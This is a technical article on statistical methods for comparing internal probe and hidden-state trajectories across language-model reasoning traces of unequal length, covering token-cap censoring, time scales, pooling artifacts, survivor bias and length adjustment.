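# Comparing internal trajectories across reasoning traces of different length: statistical methods

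## What an internal trajectory is and how it is recorded

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of processing blocks called layers. The vector that a layer outputs at a given token position is called a hidden state. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 30 layers, and each hidden state typically holds about 4,000 numbers.

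Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A trace is the reasoning text a model generates for one question. A trajectory is the sequence of internal measurements a researcher takes along one trace. These measurements may be the hidden states themselves or a number computed from each one. A common choice is a probe score, which researchers compute by applying a trained classifier or a fixed direction to a hidden state. For example, a probe score may estimate whether the answer will be correct.

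Researchers compare trajectories to find out how right answers differ from wrong ones, how models differ, or what changes when a problem gets harder. Most statistical methods for such curves assume that they all cover the same interval, but one trace may run to 300 tokens and the next to 30,000. An average at token 5,000 therefore describes only the traces that got that far, which are rarely a random sample.

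### How traces end

A trace ends naturally when the model stops reasoning, and no trajectory exists after that point. Generation can also stop before the model finishes, when it reaches a token cap that the researcher set in advance. Statisticians call this censoring, because the natural ending would have come after the cap and so was not observed.

One model's attempts at the same question can differ in both length and outcome. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) includes three attempts by Qwen3-8B at a competition problem that asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, the model got a remainder wrong, rejected 97 because of it, and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still working through small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap. On the same question, the paper's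 sample attempts from Gemma4-31B finished early with the correct answer, while those from Qwen2.5 models either ended in a wrong answer or reached the cap.

Trace length is also associated with outcome on a larger scale. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sorts one model's traces on AIME25, a set of 2025 competition problems, by whether a signal computed from entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty) settles. Traces where the signal settled permanently averaged about 6,500 tokens, and 74.6% of their answers were right. Traces where it went back and forth averaged about 11,000 tokens, and 55.6% of their answers were right. The remaining 1%, where it never settled, averaged 32,678 tokens and produced no right answers. That average is just below 32,768, a common cap, so the cap may well have ended most of these traces. In such data, a comparison of correct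 and incorrect traces is therefore also a comparison of shorter and longer ones.

The cap itself decides how much of this a researcher gets to see. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark under four caps:

| Token cap | Share of traces cut off |
|---|---|
| 512 | 45.0% |
| 600 | 36.0% |
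| 1,280 | 3.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.4% |

The median length stayed at about 470 tokens under the first three caps, so the median doesn't reveal that a cap is cutting traces short. The share of traces that the same cap cuts short also varies by model and dataset. In samples of 50 problems, 600 tokens were enough for every trace of this model on grade-school arithmetic and for 70% on MATH-500. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on long reasoning traces, the figures were 86.7% and 40%.

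### Notation

Let $i$ be a question and $r$ one of the traces generated for it. Let $N_{ir}$ be the length in tokens that the trace would have if it ended naturally, and let $C$ be the token cap, so the recorded length is $\min(N_{ir}, C)$. The hidden state at token position $t$ is the vector $h_{ir}(t)$, and $x_{ir}(t)$ is the number read from it. Most of the methods below work on the curve $x_{ir}(t)$, written $x(t)$ when only one trace is discussed. A study with several models or layers needs an additional index for each.

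The curve can be missing beyond the recorded data either because it does not exist there ($t > N_{ir}$) or because the researcher stopped the model before it produced that part ($C < t \le N_{ir}$). Both cases appear as empty cells in a spreadsheet, but they call for different treatment.

Studies also need a convention for position zero. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, defines $h(0)$ as the state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model picks its first generated token, and $h(1)$ as the state at that first generated token. If two studies start counting one token apart, their trajectories will differ most at the beginning, where the state often moves a lot.

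### Which part of the output counts as reasoning

Models trained to reason usually put their reasoning between thinking tags, so the closing tag marks exactly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Ordinary instruction-tuned models don't use these tags, so the researcher has to infer the boundary.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts while correcting for trace length, so they had to handle models both with and without thinking tags. For the tagged models, they used the thinking block. For the others, they cut the output at the first sign of an answer, which was the opening of a code block in programming, the boxed final answer in mathematics, or the word SATISFIABLE or UNSATISFIABLE in logic puzzles. If there was no such sign, they kept the whole output.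 In programming, a tag marked the boundary in 37% of traces and a code block in 60%, while the remaining 3% had no boundary.

These rules can place the boundary at very different points in different models' outputs. On programming problems, the median boundary fell 97% of the way through the output for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, but at 38% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which starts writing code early. Gjølbye and colleagues tested the effect of the boundary by repeating their analysis on the full output instead of the cut trace. The correlation between difficulty and path shape shifted by an average of 0.009 for reasoning models and 0.090 for instruction-tuned models, and the largest shift was 0.221. Nearly all the uncertainty from the choice of boundary is therefore in the results for the instruction-tuned models. Studies that compare the two kinds of model should run the analysis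 under at least two boundary rules and report both results.

Anderson marks the boundary by instructing the model in the prompt to write "Final:" or "Verdict:" before its answer, and stores the marker's position with the complete trajectory. This method depends on the model following the instruction, but it lets a later analyst divide the same data differently.

The last recorded point deserves a separate check because it may not be the last step of the trace. Cochran measured uncertainty by stopping a trace after each step, letting the model continue five times from there, and computing the entropy of the five answers. When a trace had already finished, the model often had nothing left to generate after the last step, so the last usable point was the one before it. This happened in 65 of the 67 finished traces in a sample of 100, and in none of the 33 that the cap had cut off. The "final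 entropy" of those 65 traces therefore left out the step that states the answer, where entropy should be lowest.

### How often to sample

The most fine-grained option is to record the model's state at every token. Anderson did this by first generating the complete text, then running the model again over the prompt and text together and recording the final-layer states. This avoids the bookkeeping errors that can occur when software returns states during generation.

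Storage limits how many hidden states one can keep. In a model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per hidden state, at two bytes per number, a single trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 6.6 gigabytes across all layers. Gjølbye and colleagues kept every tenth token at five evenly spaced layers, which reduces the same trace to about 51 megabytes. Their archive, with five traces per question for most models, still takes up about 3 terabytes, and saving the states slowed generation substantially. Sampling every $k$ tokens also gives each trace a second length, the number of stored points, which is roughly $N_{ir}/k$. Researchers should specify which of the two they mean by "length".

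Coarser sampling discards the token-level movement between stored points, which matters only if that movement is informative. Anderson found that successive steps of the trajectory point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4, and interprets this as an oscillation inherent in the architecture. However, points scattered independently around a fixed centre also give a cosine of about −0.5 between successive steps, because a point far from the centre is usually followed by one closer to it. Much of the reversal Anderson found may therefore reflect only which word came next.

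That is one argument for sampling at sentence ends, as Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) did in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. They found that jumps between sentences were orders of magnitude larger than jumps between tokens, which they took to be mostly syntax. Sampling at sentence ends lowers the resolution, however. Their roughly 9,800 trajectories contain about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence jumps, or about four per trace. They also dropped jumps below a minimum size. This is reasonable for fitting a model of typical jumps, but it distorts comparisons of curves over time, because a trace loses the points where little changes and its position count no longer matches either tokens or sentences.

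When a trajectory is sampled once per reasoning step, its length depends on how the model formats its output. Cochran's prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the software looked for blank lines between steps. The median trace had 7 steps for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2 for Mistral-7B when counted by blank lines, but 25 and 8 when counted by line breaks. Under the blank-line rule, 14% of Mistral's traces on grade-school problems had fewer than two usable steps and were excluded, compared with at most 1.7% for each of the other three models. Cochran also limited each trace to 8 steps to save money. About half of the Qwen traces on MATH-500 had at least 8, and when a trace had more, its last point combined everything from the eighth step on. Step counts are comparable across models only if the rule finds the same kind of unit in each, which someone has to check by reading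 a sample of the output.

### From vectors to a few numbers

Few analyses work on thousands of coordinates at once. The usual reduction is a linear probe. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, use the standard form

$$x(t) = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{h(t) - \mu}{s} + b\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate in the training data, the division goes coordinate by coordinate, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that training finds, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Leaving out $\sigma$ gives a plain projection onto the direction $w$, which suits averaging better because it does not flatten out near 0 and 1.

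The training data for $w$ must come from questions that do not appear in the comparison. With 4,000 coordinates and a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate any labelling perfectly, including a random one. The data must be split by question rather than by trace, because traces of the same question resemble each other and tend to share an outcome, so a probe can score well by using features that identify the question. Gjølbye and colleagues split by question for this reason.

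Goel and colleagues measured how much this matters in their own data, arithmetic chains into which they had planted errors. Holding out whole problems changed detection performance by at most 0.003 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly because every problem appears both with and without an error, so recognising the problem does not reveal the label. Recognising the question can help a probe for correctness, however, because models mostly answer easy questions correctly but not hard ones.

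The other common reduction is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 of these directions, which account for about half of the total variance, so this reduction can miss a difference between groups that lies in the other half. Trace length also affects the fit. A trace of 10,000 tokens contributes ten times as many points as one of 1,000, so the components mostly describe long traces unless the analyst takes the same number of points from each trace.

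### Trends that come from the processing

Raw probe scores are jumpy. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to tell in advance whether a model's final response would be harmful, and scores read at single tokens moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is natural to smooth such a curve by pooling, which means combining everything up to position $t$. The two usual forms are the running mean and the running maximum:

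$$\bar{x}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t} x(u), \qquad x^{\max}(t) = \max_{u \le t} x(u).$$

Both can produce a trend that the scores do not have. Take two series of five scores that are identical except at position 2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, running mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| A, running maximum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
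| Series B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B, running mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| B, running maximum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Series A starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.10, but its running mean ends higher than it began and its running maximum more than doubles. A running maximum can never fall, and it rises even on pure noise. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after 10 draws, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. Longer traces therefore tend to have higher maxima even when they differ only in length.

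The scores of traces A and B differ only at the second position, by 0.40, but their running means differ at every position from the second onward, by 0.20, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08. In general, a change of size $\delta$ at one position shifts the running mean by $\delta/t$ at that position and every later one, where $t$ is the position number. If two groups of traces differed in this way, plots of their average running means would seem to diverge early and stay apart.

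The running mean also responds more slowly as the trace goes on, because a new score enters with weight $1/t$. Suppose the score stays at 0.2 for 1,000 tokens, then jumps to 0.9 and stays there. The running mean takes another 1,000 tokens to get halfway to 0.9. If the jump came after 100 tokens, it would take only 100 more. If the trace ends soon after a late jump, the pooled curve hardly shows it.

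Goel and colleagues identify this smearing in their own curves. They applied the probe to the running mean of the hidden states, which for a linear probe is equivalent to averaging its readings. In traces with a planted error, the score crossed the alarm threshold once the wrong number entered the mean and stayed above it for the rest of the sequence. Such a curve cannot show whether the model's state remained altered or the average simply retained the old readings. A second result suggests that the average is responsible. At layer 0, where the vectors are token embeddings that the model has not yet processed, a probe on the last token performs at chance (0.50), while a probe on the mean over all tokens reaches about 0.91 because that mean includes the wrong numbers themselves. Goel and colleagues use the last token by default when tracing where information arises.

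Pooling can still be the right choice for prediction. In experiments by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, probes separating harmful from harmless responses had an average score of 72.0 on single tokens, 91.3 with mean pooling and 92.5 with maximum pooling. Guessing would score 50. The researchers prefer the maximum for their curves because, they argue, a running mean becomes unresponsive as the trace gets longer.

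They take the running maximum separately in each coordinate of an intermediate vector and compute the score afterwards, so their score can fall, unlike the running maximum in the table. For example, if the score is the first coordinate minus the second, and the running maxima go from (3, 0) to (3, 4), the score drops from 3 to −1. Each coordinate's maximum still never falls, and how far it rises depends on how many tokens have gone by. A slope in such a curve is therefore weak evidence that the model's state was changing at that moment.

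For questions about timing, a moving average over a fixed number of tokens is safer. Once the window has filled, it treats early and late positions alike, and a brief change stops affecting the average after one window length. The window has to be the same width for all traces, and the unsmoothed values should be saved as well.

### What to keep for each trace

Many later problems cannot be fixed if the record leaves out necessary information. Jiang and colleagues record five fields per response: the question, the model configuration, the token cap, the recorded length, and a code for the ending, which is 1 for a correct completion, 2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a response cut off by the cap. They cannot tell from these records whether a response finished exactly at the cap or was interrupted by it, so they count both as censored. Generation software commonly reports why it stopped, and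 saving that flag distinguishes the two cases. Comparing trajectories requires somewhat more data than these fields provide.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Question identifier | Keeps traces of one question together when fitting probes and when testing |
| Recorded length and token cap | Fixes where the curve stops |
| Reason for ending | Separates a natural ending from censoring |
| Outcome: correct, incorrect or unknown | A censored trace has no outcome yet |
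| Model version, prompt, temperature, cap on choices, seed | Defines the population that the traces come from |
| Boundary position and the rule that found it | Allows a different cut later |
| Layer, sampling interval, first position | Fixes what $t$ means |
| The generated tokens | Allows nearly everything else to be recomputed |

Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and many studies also sample only from the most likely tokens. Gjølbye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, capped traces at 32,768 tokens and fixed a seed for each run. Anderson stopped at 512 tokens and always took the most likely token, which yields one trace per question, so variation between traces of the same question cannot be measured.

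The shortcut of marking every unfinished trace as incorrect in the outcome field can understate a model's accuracy when the token limit is tight. Cochran reports 34.0% accuracy on grade-school problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, far below what the model can do, and attributes this to the 600-token limit.

The settings alone are not enough to reproduce a trace. When Cochran reran the MATH-500 problems at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the cap, which was higher, the two runs gave the same answer on only 47.6% of them. Cochran also had not kept the text of the sampled continuations, so could not recompute the curves to check whether the missing last step had affected the results. The tokens of a 10,000-token trace take up about 40 kilobytes. With those tokens and the original model, a second pass like Anderson's can recover the hidden states at any layer and sampling interval, up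 to small numerical differences.

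## Choosing the time scale and the traces to compare

Before averaging trajectories, a researcher has to decide how to count position in a trace and which traces to include. By default, most plots show position as the number of tokens from the start and, at each token, the average over traces that have not yet ended. This average correctly describes those traces, but it may not give the exact difference the researcher wants to estimate (the estimand).

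A time scale is a way of counting position in a trace. The simplest counts tokens from the start. Only this scale and those based on steps or past events are available while the model is still writing. Counting tokens back from the end lines up the last part of every trace. Share completed divides the position by the trace's length, so every trace runs from 0 to 100%. These last two scales need the natural ending, so they can't be used for a trace that the token cap cut off.

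Researchers can also measure time in steps or from an event such as the first self-correction. However, two traces at the same step may be at different stages of the work. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* that step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and carry out the main calculation in another.

A trace is still running at token $t$ if it has not ended by then. A survivor average is the mean over only the traces still running at $t$. A fixed cohort is the same set of traces followed over a stretch of tokens where all of them are running. When comparing two models, one can also keep only the questions on which both models' traces run past a chosen token $T$.

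Write $A$ and $B$ for the two models, $E$ for an average and $N$ for the natural length, and read the vertical bar as "among those with". Four common target quantities are then:

$$\Delta_{\text{running}}(t) = E[x^A(t) \mid N^A \ge t] - E[x^B(t) \mid N^B \ge t]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{both}}(t) = E[x^A(t) - x^B(t) \mid N^A \ge T,\ N^B \ge T], \quad t \le T$$

$$\Delta_{\text{share}}(s) = E[x^A(sN^A)] - E[x^B(sN^B)]$$

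$$\Delta_{\text{end}}(k) = E[x^A(N^A - k) \mid N^A > k] - E[x^B(N^B - k) \mid N^B > k]$$

$\Delta_{\text{running}}$ uses a separate condition for each model, so the two averages may be taken over different questions. $\Delta_{\text{both}}$ uses one condition for both models. The table lists these and other choices.

| Traces that count | Time scale | Question it answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
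| Those still running | Tokens from the start | What does a trace that has got this far look like? | The group changes as traces end |
| A fixed cohort | Tokens from the start | How do traces that reach token $T$ change on the way there? | Leaves out short traces |
| Those that would reach $T$ under both conditions | Tokens from the start | How do the conditions differ at this token on the same questions? | Leaves out questions that either condition finishes early |
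| All, with "ended" as a possible state | Tokens from the start | How many have finished, and how are the rest doing? | Yields several numbers instead of one curve |
| All, as if none had ended | Tokens from the start | What if the model had kept reasoning? | Extrapolates to states that never existed |
| All that ended naturally | Share completed | What do traces look like halfway through? | Halfway is a different token in each trace |
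| All that ended naturally | Tokens before the end | What happens as the model approaches its ending? | Short traces drop out further back |
| Those that contain the event | Tokens or steps from the event | What happens around, say, a self-correction? | Says nothing about traces without one |

### One set of questions on three time scales

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 60 easy and 40 hard questions once. A takes 1,000 tokens on each easy question and B takes 2,000. Both take 4,000 on each hard question.

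In case 1, the score never changes within a trace. For both models, it is 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. At token 1,500, A has only its 40 hard traces left, so its survivor average is 0.40. B still has all 100 traces running, so its average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The plot shows a gap of 0.24, although every question has the same score in both models. When position is measured as the share of the trace completed, every trace counts at every position, and both models average 0.64 throughout.

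In case 2, every score stays at 0.2 until token 800, then jumps to 0.8, so A and B have identical averages at each token. Halfway through each trace, the averages differ. A's easy traces are only at token 500 and still score 0.2, while its hard traces are at token 2,000 and score 0.8, so A averages 0.44. B's easy traces are already at token 1,000, so B averages 0.80.

In case 3, the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 comes 200 tokens before the end of each trace. At token 900, A's easy traces have risen and its hard ones have not, so A's mean is 0.56. None of B's traces have risen, so B's mean is 0.20. Only counting tokens back from the end of each trace shows that the two models behave alike.

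| Averages for A and B | Tokens from the start | Share completed | Tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: constant scores | 0.40 and 0.64 (token 1,500) | No gap | 0.40 and 0.64 (1,500 before) |
| Case 2: rise at token 800 | No gap | 0.44 and 0.80 (at 50%) | 0.44 and 0.80 (500 before) |
| Case 3: rise 200 tokens before the end | 0.56 and 0.20 (token 900) | 0.56 and 0.20 (at 85%) | No gap |

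All of these averages are calculated correctly. In case 2, A's traces do have lower scores halfway through, but only because halfway comes at an earlier token in A's easy traces. A and B both become confident at token 800, so the gap does not mean that B becomes confident sooner.

Case 1 also shows that fixing a cohort within each model is not enough. If the cohort is the traces that reach token 1,500, A's contains only the 40 hard questions and B's contains all 100. Each curve is now correctly flat, since no score changes over time, but there is still a gap of 0.24 between them. The gap disappears only if both models are compared on the same questions, which leaves the 40 hard ones, where both curves are at 0.40. That comparison excludes the easy questions, where the two models' traces differ in length.

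In real data, a researcher doesn't know in advance which case applies, but can get some idea by plotting the token where each trace's score rises against the trace's length. In case 2, the points lie on a flat line at 800. In case 3, they lie on a line with slope 1, at token 800 for a trace of 1,000 tokens and at 3,800 for one of 4,000. If the rise came at a fixed share of the trace, the points would lie on a line through the origin. It is best to make this plot with questions set aside for the purpose, because a researcher who tries several scales on the main data and keeps the one with the clearest gap will often find a gap that isn't there.

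Published results can have this ambiguity. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) puts all traces on a common relative axis and finds that the hidden states of correct and incorrect traces differ most in how fast they change near the end of generation. The two groups may really end differently, but a difference in length could also explain the result. If every trace had the same burst of change in its last 200 tokens, the burst would fill 20% of a 1,000-token trace and 5% of a 4,000-token one. If the correct traces were shorter, this alone would produce a gap between the groups near the end. Plotting the same data by the number of tokens before the end would distinguish between the two explanations.

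### What studies of ageing can teach

Researchers who follow old people over time have the same difficulty, because some participants die during the study. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with four invented people who take a 100-point test of cognitive functioning every year from age 70 to 75. One scores 90 every time. Another declines steadily from 84 to 74. A third scores 84, 80 and 76 and then dies, and the last scores 65, 50 and 35 and then dies.

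The average score among the living rises from 80.75 at age 70 to 82 at age 75, even though nobody improves, because the two people who die had the lowest scores. A straight line fitted to all the recorded scores rises by 0.92 points a year. The two people who live to 75 lose an average of 1 point a year, and the two who die lose 9.5. Extending the lines of the two who die to age 75 gives an average loss of 5.25 points a year across everyone, but it also gives one of them a score of −10 on a test whose lowest possible score is 0. Common regression models for repeated measurements automatically make a milder version of this extension.

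The spread also occurs in real data. Kurland and colleagues fitted several models to data from 3,814 participants in a study of heart health, 36% of whom died during follow-up. For people who entered at 70, the expected score at 79 was 77 points in a model that treats everyone as if they had lived, and 87 points among those still alive. Both figures are valid because they estimate different quantities, so Kurland and colleagues advise choosing the question first and using it to determine the model.

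Clinical trials now have official guidance along these lines. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) applies its four strategies. Analysts can estimate what would have happened without the deaths, count death as part of the outcome, measure patients only while they are alive, or compare only patients who would survive under either treatment. Each strategy has a counterpart among the target quantities for traces.

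Much of this carries over to language models. A trace that has ended has no hidden state, just as a dead person has no test score. A trace that the cap cut off resembles a living participant who dropped out. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* describes a study of Swedish twins in which 24% of the lung measurements were missing because of death and 27% because of dropout. To estimate the average among living twins, the analysts had to make assumptions about those who dropped out.

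A common token cap is easier to deal with because the record up to the cap is complete for every trace still running, so the survivor average requires no such assumption. The cap becomes a problem when the analysis depends on where each trace ends. When Kurland and colleagues measured time backwards from death, they had to exclude the 64% of participants who were still alive at the end of the study. Excluding capped traces likewise removes the longest ones, which were nearly half of the data under Cochran's tightest cap.

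The table's "as if none had ended" row is sometimes legitimate too. It treats the traces as what epidemiologists call an "immortal cohort". *Accommodating informative dropout and death* lists two situations where this makes sense: when deaths are unrelated to the outcome, and when the outcome keeps a definite value after death, as total medical costs do. Some curves for traces also keep a definite value after the trace ends. He and colleagues, for example, cut traces off at various points, appended "The answer is" and let the model complete the sentence 128 times. The share of correct completions measures how well the model could answer if it had to stop there. Once the model has finished, its answer stands, so it is reasonable to carry that result forward, but no similar argument applies to a hidden state.

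Survivors in an ageing study tend to be the healthier participants, but a reasoning trace often ends because the model has solved the problem. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which tests Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, finds that incorrect answers tend to have longer traces than correct ones. The traces still running late are therefore disproportionately those that will end in incorrect answers, and the average estimated correctness of the remaining traces will tend to fall, whereas the ageing studies would suggest a rise.

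This also makes "alive and healthy", the combined outcome that Kurland and colleagues recommend for describing a whole group, awkward for traces, because scoring an ended trace as a failure would penalise a model for finishing quickly. It is better to report the separate shares of traces that have finished correctly, finished incorrectly, and are still running. Accuracy among finished traces is not enough on its own because, as Jiang and colleagues note, the set of finished traces changes with the token budget. Suppose 50 of 100 traces finish by token 1,000, 45 of them correctly, and all 100 finish by token 4,000, 65 of them correctly. Accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, although the number of correct answers grows by 20.

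Researchers who study models can also do things that epidemiologists cannot. They can raise the cap and rerun the traces, and they can give both models the same question, many times if necessary, and count how often each runs past token $T$. Kurland and colleagues could not observe how long a woman in their study would have lived as a man, so they had to rely on assumptions they could not test. A single sampled trace still has no exact counterpart in the other model, so the researcher needs a rule such as "keep the questions on which at least nine of ten traces from each model reach $T$".

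Appending a word such as "wait" can make a model continue past the point where it would have stopped. The added text shows how the model responds to this intervention, but it does not recover a missing part of the original trace.

### When to adjust for length

Researchers often compare only traces of similar length, or control for length in a regression. Whether this helps depends on why length differs between the groups.

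Length is a confounder if it influences both which group a trace belongs to and the measurement. Suppose a researcher compares traces that contain a self-correction with traces that don't. A longer trace has more chances to contain one. If the measurement is the highest probe score in the trace, it also tends to rise with length, as any running maximum does. The groups would differ even if self-correction had no connection with the model's internal state, so adjusting for length is right in this case.

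More often the real confounder is the question. Hard questions lead to longer traces and more wrong answers, so pooled correct and incorrect traces come largely from different questions. He and colleagues measured how far this can mislead. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models and trained a probe on hidden states taken about 15% of the way through, with the correctness of the final answer as the label. They then computed how often the probe ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing:

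| Benchmark (average of four models) | Traces from different questions | Traces from the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of what this probe picked up early in the trace was therefore information about the question. Traces of the same question can still differ internally. When He and colleagues trained on pairs of traces from the same question and read the states near the end, the figures ranged from 0.61 to 0.94.

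Comparing within questions removes difficulty, but it leaves an association with length. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models. They subtracted each question's average from the length and from the correctness of its traces, and correlated what was left:

$$\text{corr}\big(N_{ir} - \bar{N}_i,\; y_{ir} - \bar{y}_i\big),$$

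where $y_{ir}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For most models the correlation was negative, so that even on the same question the shorter traces were more often right. The pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems.

Such a comparison can only use questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and these are also the questions where accuracy varies most with length. *To Think or Not to Think (2026)* finds that accuracy stays high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones, almost regardless of trace length. On the questions in between, accuracy peaks when a trace is about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and falls on either side of that length. A linear correction for length would miss this rise and fall.

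Feng and colleagues argue that length is mostly a proxy for the share of steps spent on approaches the model later abandons. That share predicted correctness better than length did, and accuracy rose substantially when the model continued from incorrect traces with the abandoned parts removed. If they are right, adjusting for length partly removes the effect of abandoned approaches, which may be what researchers comparing correct and incorrect reasoning want to measure.

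Sometimes the condition itself changes trace length. For example, two models answering the same questions may write traces of different lengths because of their training. Length is then a mediator: the condition affects length, which in turn affects the measurement. Controlling for length removes the part of the effect that acts through it. Suppose reasoning training raises a score by 0.10 at any given length but also adds 2,000 tokens, and every extra 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.04. The total effect is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, but a regression that controls for length gives 0.10.

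Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not always towards the null* that this mistake can also make effects look larger, contrary to widespread belief. In their simulation, better-educated women have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than others. Controlling for smoking raises the difference to 13 points, because education reduces smoking and smoking increases the risk. If the effect through the mediator is strong enough, controlling for the mediator can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Smit and colleagues add that an estimate is biased only relative to a stated target. Someone who wants the difference at equal length may control for length, provided that nothing unmeasured affects both length and score.

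A study of instruction following gives an idea of the sizes involved. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off and checked whether the final answers obeyed rules such as "no commas". On rules of exact form, thinking lowered the pass rate by 8.5 percentage points. The study then kept only pairs of answers with similar word counts:

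| Largest difference in length allowed | Pairs kept | Effect of thinking on exact-form rules |
|---|---|---|
| None set | 100% | −8.5 points |
| 30% | 58% | −1.6 points |
| 20% | 43% | −1.8 points |
| 10% | 24% | −2.3 points |

Matching discards the pairs whose length thinking changed most, so the remaining pairs may also differ in other ways. Senthil Kumar therefore calls the matched figures a robustness check and does not claim that length causes about three quarters of the harm. The study also groups prompts by the length of the answer with thinking off, which avoids that problem because thinking cannot have affected that length. Within most of these groups, thinking still harmed performance on exact-form rules.

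The same issue arises in Gjølbye and colleagues' study of how directly hidden states move from the start of a trace to its end. Across six reasoning models, paths were less direct on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. After the researchers removed the part of directness predicted by the logarithm of length, the correlation was +0.41. Difficulty makes traces longer, and length cannot make a problem harder, so length is a mediator here as well. Some of its effect is arithmetic, because a wandering path becomes less direct as it gets longer, and it makes sense to remove that part. The first correlation still describes how paths on harder problems differ overall, while the second describes how they differ from paths of the same length on easier problems.

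Controlling for length can also make conditions appear to differ when they don't. This happens when length is a collider, meaning that it is affected by both the condition and another factor that also affects the measurement. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes a randomised experiment on religious services and health in which the investigators control for how religious people are afterwards. Both the services and a deprived childhood affect religiosity, and a deprived childhood also affects health. Among equally religious people, attenders and non-attenders will tend to have had different childhoods, which biases the comparison despite the randomisation.

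Case 1 above has the same structure. The model and the difficulty of the question both determine whether a trace is still running at token 1,500, and difficulty also determines the score. Among the traces still running, all of A's questions are hard but only 40% of B's are, and this difference causes the entire gap in score.

Matching on total length does not prevent this problem. Suppose the example also includes 20 medium questions, which have a constant score of 0.6 and end at 2,000 tokens in A and 3,000 in B. At a length of 2,000 tokens, matching pairs A's medium questions with B's easy ones. The comparison then gives 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, although every question has the same score in both models. Pairing by question correctly shows no difference.

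When comparing models or training methods, matching on things that the condition cannot have changed is therefore safer. Examples are the question, a difficulty rating made beforehand, or the length of traces from a third model. The trace lengths belong in the results, next to the scores. In case 1, the results would be that A and B have the same score on every question and that A finishes the easy ones in half the tokens.

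## When traces finish early: who is left in the average

A plot of a survivor average should also show how many traces are still running at each token. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) report both in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, 367 of the harder MATH-500 problems and generated one trace per problem, capped at 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace so far, closed the copy's thinking block and had the model answer immediately, while the original continued unchanged. Their curve therefore shows how often the model would be right if it had to answer at that point.

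| Token | Traces still running | Ended in the next 512 tokens | Accuracy of an immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 367 | 9 (2.5%) | 30.0% |
| 1,024 | 358 | 39 (10.9%) | 50.6% |
| 1,536 | 319 | 49 (15.4%) | 56.1% |
| 2,048 | 270 | 48 (17.8%) | 56.7% |
| 2,560 | 222 | 30 (13.5%) | 51.8% |
| 3,072 | 192 | 20 (10.4%) | 50.0% |
| 3,584 | 172 | 21 (12.2%) | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 151 | None (token cap) | 48.3% |

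The averages at tokens 2,048 and 4,096 describe different groups, because 119 of the 270 traces still running at token 2,048 have ended by token 4,096. The last column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model starts to abandon correct answers after about 2,000 tokens. The average at token 4,096 is also less precise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 at token 512.

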